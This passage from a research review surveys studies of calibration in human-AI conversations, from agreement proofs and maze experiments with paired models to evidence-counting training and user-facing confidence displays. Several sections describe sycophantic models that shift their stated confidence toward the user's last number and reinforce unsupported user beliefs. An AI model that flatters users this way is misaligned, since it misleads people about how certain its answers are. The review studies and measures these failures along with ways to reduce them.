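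Let δ be the share of conversations that may remain in disagreement. While more than that share still are, each message lowers the average squared error over all conversations by at least ε²δ. Squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such messages. With ε and δ both at 0.1, at least 90% of conversations must end within 10 points of agreement after at most 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 messages, 500 from each party.

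That limit is a worst case. A calibrated first prediction has an average squared error of at most 0.25, which cuts the limit to about 250 messages. If every conversation were still open, the error would fall by at least 0.01 per message, so this could last for only about 25 messages.

The parties' predictions also become more accurate on average over many questions. While more than a share δ of conversations are still open, the average squared error of the latest predictions is lower than that of either party's first predictions by at least ε²δ times the number of messages so far. A single conversation can still end further from the truth than it began.

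Half of the guarantee holds even if only the model is conversation-calibrated. Each of its replies is still at least as accurate, on average, as the message it answers, apart from a small error due to grouping the numbers. Collina and colleagues give a method for making any predictive model meet this condition, whoever it talks to. However, the number of past conversations with known outcomes that the full guarantee requires grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is on the order of a billion at the same settings.

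People rarely speak in probabilities, so a second version of the protocol lets each party name only the action it prefers, such as ordering a new shield. The parties stop when each considers the other's choice almost as good as its own. The limit is then about 1/(εδ) messages, or 100.

### Agreeing without sharing everything

A person and a model can agree on a probability without having combined what they know. Suppose a warning light comes on if exactly one of two sensors has failed, and each has an independent 50% chance of having failed. The driver can check only the first sensor, and the model only the second. Whatever they find, each gives a 50% chance that the light will come on. They agree at once, but if they had shared their findings, they would have known whether it would.

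In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use an abstract version of this example and work out when agreement combines the evidence. The main requirement is that whenever the pooled information could beat a constant guess, at least one party's own information could also beat it, if only slightly. The sensors fail this because neither reading is useful without the other. The parties must also meet a stricter form of conversation calibration, in which each makes good use of its own information after every pair of numbers. Their predictions then become as accurate as the best in a chosen set of rules that use both parties' information. When ideal Bayesians agree, their shared prediction is always at least as accurate as the best linear formula based on everything the two have seen.

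These results are proofs, and neither paper tests them on people or language models.

### Whether language models meet the condition

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with pairs of models. They first show why exchanging probabilities can work better than exchanging only answers. In one of their examples, Alice's first clue puts the probability of a claim at 70%, and Bob's clue lowers it to 55%. Alice has a second clue whose meaning depends on Bob's, and combined with his it lowers the probability to 45%. If they exchange probabilities, they end at 45% and reject the claim. If they exchange only "yes" or "no", Bob says "yes", just as he would have if his clue had raised the probability to 85%. Alice can't tell which clue he had, so they stay with "yes". Over all the possible clues in this example, exchanging only answers leads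 a quarter of the time to a different decision from the one the combined clues support.

The same loss occurs when a model keeps answering "heat shield" without mentioning that its confidence has dropped from 70% to 55%.

Probabilities help only if the other party can interpret them. Shi and colleagues describe two ways in which a stated probability can go wrong:

stated = 1/2 + c × (own − 1/2) + λ × (other's last − 1/2)

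If c is above 1, the speaker is overconfident. If λ is above 0, the speaker's number moves toward the number the other party just gave, as a sycophantic model's would. With c at 1 and λ at 0.3, a model whose own estimate is 60% will say 72% to a user who has just said 90%, and 48% to one who has just said 10%. A listener who hears only "72%" can't recover the 60%, because the model would also say 72% if its own estimate were 72% and the user had said 50%. Any correction therefore has to account for the previous message.

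In the main experiment by Shi and colleagues, two copies of a model each saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze and took turns sending messages about the next move. Exchanging stated probabilities worked slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini than exchanging proposed moves, and about as well or worse for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano.

Shi and colleagues then corrected the models' stated probabilities with a small neural network trained on 100 other mazes. The network's inputs are these probabilities and the message before them, so it works on closed models, whereas MTCal needs a model's internal activations. After four messages, the correction had at least doubled every model's average success rate. It also greatly reduced the models' errors in conversation calibration.

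Part of this gain came from the exit always being at the bottom right, which made the correct move down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for "up" or "left" with an even split between "down" and "right" worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better than the rule.

Sending more information didn't help. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano sent each other their full written replies, they solved almost none of the mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it saw the whole map.

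### Whether people meet it

No one appears to have tested people for conversation calibration, which would require recording both parties' numerical confidence at every step of many conversations. Evidence suggests that people would often fail such a test. A conversation-calibrated user would not become overconfident after seeing a model's answer, but participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment did, especially when they also saw the model's confidence.

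*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Advice that contradicted a person's tentative view raised their confidence, when it should normally have lowered it. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants asked for advice less often, withheld judgment somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers. This suggests that carelessness explains part of the failure. Everyday AI advice is right more often than the advice in these experiments, so ordinary users may do better.

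A developer could correct a user's stated confidence numbers before the model reads them, just as Shi and colleagues corrected the models' numbers. This would protect the model from the user's overconfidence but not change what the user believes.

### Measures that act on one path

Other measures don't try to make the whole exchange calibrated. They weaken one or two of the paths along which confidence can grow.

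| Measure | Path it mainly affects | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to count repeated evidence once | User to model, model to itself | Models and a simulated user |
| Reminding the model during the conversation | Model to itself, user to model | Simulated users |
| Showing confidence or sources | Model to user | People |
| Recording the user's judgment first | Model to user | People |
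| Telling users how much they rely on the model | Model to user, user to self | People |

Two more methods have only been simulated. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, delusional spirals became less common when the chatbot could state only true facts or when the user knew that it might flatter her.

### Training a model to recognise repeated evidence

Suppose the driver tells the model that her neighbour also suspects the heat shield. This is new evidence if the neighbour looked under the car, but not if he only read the model's earlier reply on her phone, because then his suspicion came from the model.

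Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, to treat these cases differently. Each training example was a set of invented reports about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. The text gave the starting probability and each source's track record, and stated whether each report was a new measurement or a repeat of an earlier one. Readers can calculate the correct probability exactly from this information by counting each measurement once.

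Ordinary training would show the model many such examples with the correct probabilities. Huang and colleagues added rules about pairs of examples. Adding a repeat must leave the model's log-odds unchanged, and adding a new measurement must change them by the same amount no matter how many repeats came before it. The table compares the two kinds of training. The first two rows are in log-odds, and lower is better. In the last row, 1 is ideal.

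| | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, with rules | Phi, ordinary | Phi, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in response to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight repeats | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Extra response to new evidence over a copy | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The new rules cut errors in how models responded to new evidence by 41% to 44% and cut drift by 89% to 91%. Each repeat in the drift test showed the model its own previous confidence score. After ordinary training, eight of these repeats shifted Qwen's confidence enough to move a 50% belief to 73% or 27%.

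A model could also avoid drift by ignoring everything it hears. The last row tests for this by comparing responses to reports with the same author and the same reading, one labelled a new measurement and the other a copy. After ordinary training, the models hardly distinguished between them. With the rules, the difference in their responses was more than three-quarters of the correct size.

Huang and colleagues then had a simulated user repeat each model's conclusion back to it one to three times per round, depending on her trust and the model's confidence. A user whose trust started at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 would repeat the conclusion once if the model was 60% confident and three times if it was 95% confident. After three rounds, the models trained with the rules had drifted less, responded better to new evidence and ended closer to the correct probability. Their errors on these measures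 were 65% to 77% smaller for Qwen and 79% to 91% smaller for Phi.

The simulated user is a fixed formula, and no people took part. The training also relies on correct labels, which real conversations rarely provide. A chatbot can check whether a user is repeating its own earlier reply, but it can't check where the neighbour got his opinion. If it wrongly assumes he is repeating what it said, it will dismiss an independent observation and stay less confident than it should be. The trained models' probabilities were less accurate on questions whose starting probabilities and track records differed from those in training.

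### Reminding the model during a conversation

Developers can influence a model without retraining it by inserting instructions into the conversation. *Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, a pilot by Liu, Zheng and colleagues from a 2026 machine-learning workshop, tested periodic grounding. This method repeats an instruction at intervals to bring the model back to what the evidence supports. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations, one with periodic grounding, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored all 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the model confirmed unsupported beliefs.

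Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73). It scored only 0.03 points lower than the single instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pilot therefore provides some evidence that instructing the model helps, but doesn't yet show that repeating the instruction adds any benefit. The effect of a single instruction may take more than twelve turns to fade, and a study with only nine users could have missed a moderate difference.

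The judges may also have guessed which conversations had received the intervention. Liu and colleagues removed the prompts before scoring, but a simple classifier could still identify the condition from the model's replies 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. A model that refused to confirm anything would also score well on this scale, so we can't tell from the scores whether grounding makes a model doubt users who are right.

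### Showing confidence and sources to the user

A chat interface could display the model's confidence beside each reply, so that users don't have to infer it from the wording. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several displays, including high and low labels, percentages and information about sources. The 5,151 participants read a reply about gardening, mathematics or medicine, rated its accuracy and how much they trusted the chatbot, then learned whether the reply was right and rated it again.

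The displays had small effects on the first ratings and none on the second. The second result isn't a failure of the displays, because people no longer need an indicator once they know the answer. It fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people discounted a persistently wrong assistant only after feedback. Participants were sceptical of medical replies whichever display they saw. Warren and colleagues measured opinions of the chatbot after a single reply, so the displays' effect on users' own confidence over a conversation remains unknown.

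In interviews, eight users interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings within one interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead someone who doesn't read it as the chance that the answer is right.

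Displays can also create too much doubt. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of a model's output made people less likely to rely on it too much but more likely to reject correct answers.

### Recording the user's judgment first

If a user writes down her own answer and confidence before seeing the model's, she has a record that the conversation can't change. She can compare it with her later view and ask what evidence explains any difference. Recording judgments first also helps researchers. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), a study of how people judge the credibility of online posts, compares the influence of an AI's rating with that of people's own opinions using only the judgments they gave before seeing the rating. An "initial" judgment given afterward may already reflect the rating.

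*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, tested two ways for doctors to use a customised version of ChatGPT. One group first diagnosed the case without AI, then pasted the case and their own answers into the chatbot, discussed its second opinion and could revise their answers. The other group could use the AI from the start.

When a doctor writes down her diagnosis before consulting the model and then pastes it in, the model can't have influenced her answer, but her answer can influence the model's. It would be safer for the model to give its own diagnosis before it sees hers. Even then, people may find it harder to abandon an opinion they have written down.

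### Feedback on how much users rely on the model

Another option is to tell people how they have been using the model. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, participants practised adding and multiplying fractions with an assistant that gave full solutions only on request. Between problems, some saw a message that described how much help they had asked for, explained what this meant for their learning, and encouraged them to reflect on how well they understood the material.

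These messages cut the odds of asking for a full solution by about half. On a later test without AI, they raised the odds of a right answer by about 50%, so someone who would otherwise have scored 60% would score about 69%. Offering more points for asking for less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

So feedback can reduce reliance, but it didn't noticeably help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A message about confidence might work better for that. It could tell the driver that her confidence has risen from 60% to 95% since the conversation began, although nobody has looked under the car. No one appears to have tested such a message.

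### What misplaced doubt costs

Most of these measures work by making someone less sure, so they are easy to overdo, and a predictable fall in confidence fails the same test as a predictable rise. Suppose the driver is well calibrated and 80% sure that the heat shield is the problem. A model that doubts every claim gives her no information about this one, so she should stay at 80%. If she drops to 65% because of its doubts, she is underconfident by 15 points. If a new shield is worth ordering only when the chance is above 75%, she will wrongly decide against it.

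In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of misplaced doubt in 50 people over 1,000 trials. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and gave a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a given kind it contained. An AI that had analysed a blurrier version replied with its own set of plausible numbers. Participants looked again, revised their range, saw the AI's updated set and gave a final range. The table shows how often people changed their minds, depending on whether the AI's set contained the right number, with one row for each of two versions of the AI.

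| Person's first range | AI's set included the right number | AI's set left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Included it | 5.1% dropped it | 35.3% dropped it |
| Left it out | 35.8% found it | 6.4% found it |

Some of this difference may come from the pictures, because pictures that confuse the AI are probably also harder for people. But Noorani and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of the AI, and people gave up more of their right answers when their version was allowed to leave those answers out more often.

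The harm and the benefit are each roughly 30 percentage points. If this carries over to chats, a model that challenges users will help only if it corrects their mistakes more often than it casts doubt on their right answers.

Noorani and colleagues' method lets the user set a limit on each of two kinds of error. A program uses one cutoff for answers the person has already proposed and another for answers she hasn't. The AI's set includes each answer whose estimated likelihood passes the relevant cutoff. After each question, the program loosens a cutoff if the AI has just made the kind of error that cutoff controls, and otherwise tightens it slightly. Over T questions, each error rate can exceed its limit by at most (1 + η)/(ηT), where η sets how far the cutoffs move each time. With η at 0.1, that is 1.1 percentage points after 1,000 questions, however people behave.

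A set that includes nearly every answer would keep the error rate low but give the user very little information. The method also requires a list of possible answers and someone to reveal the right one after each question, so it can't be used for most of what people ask a chatbot.
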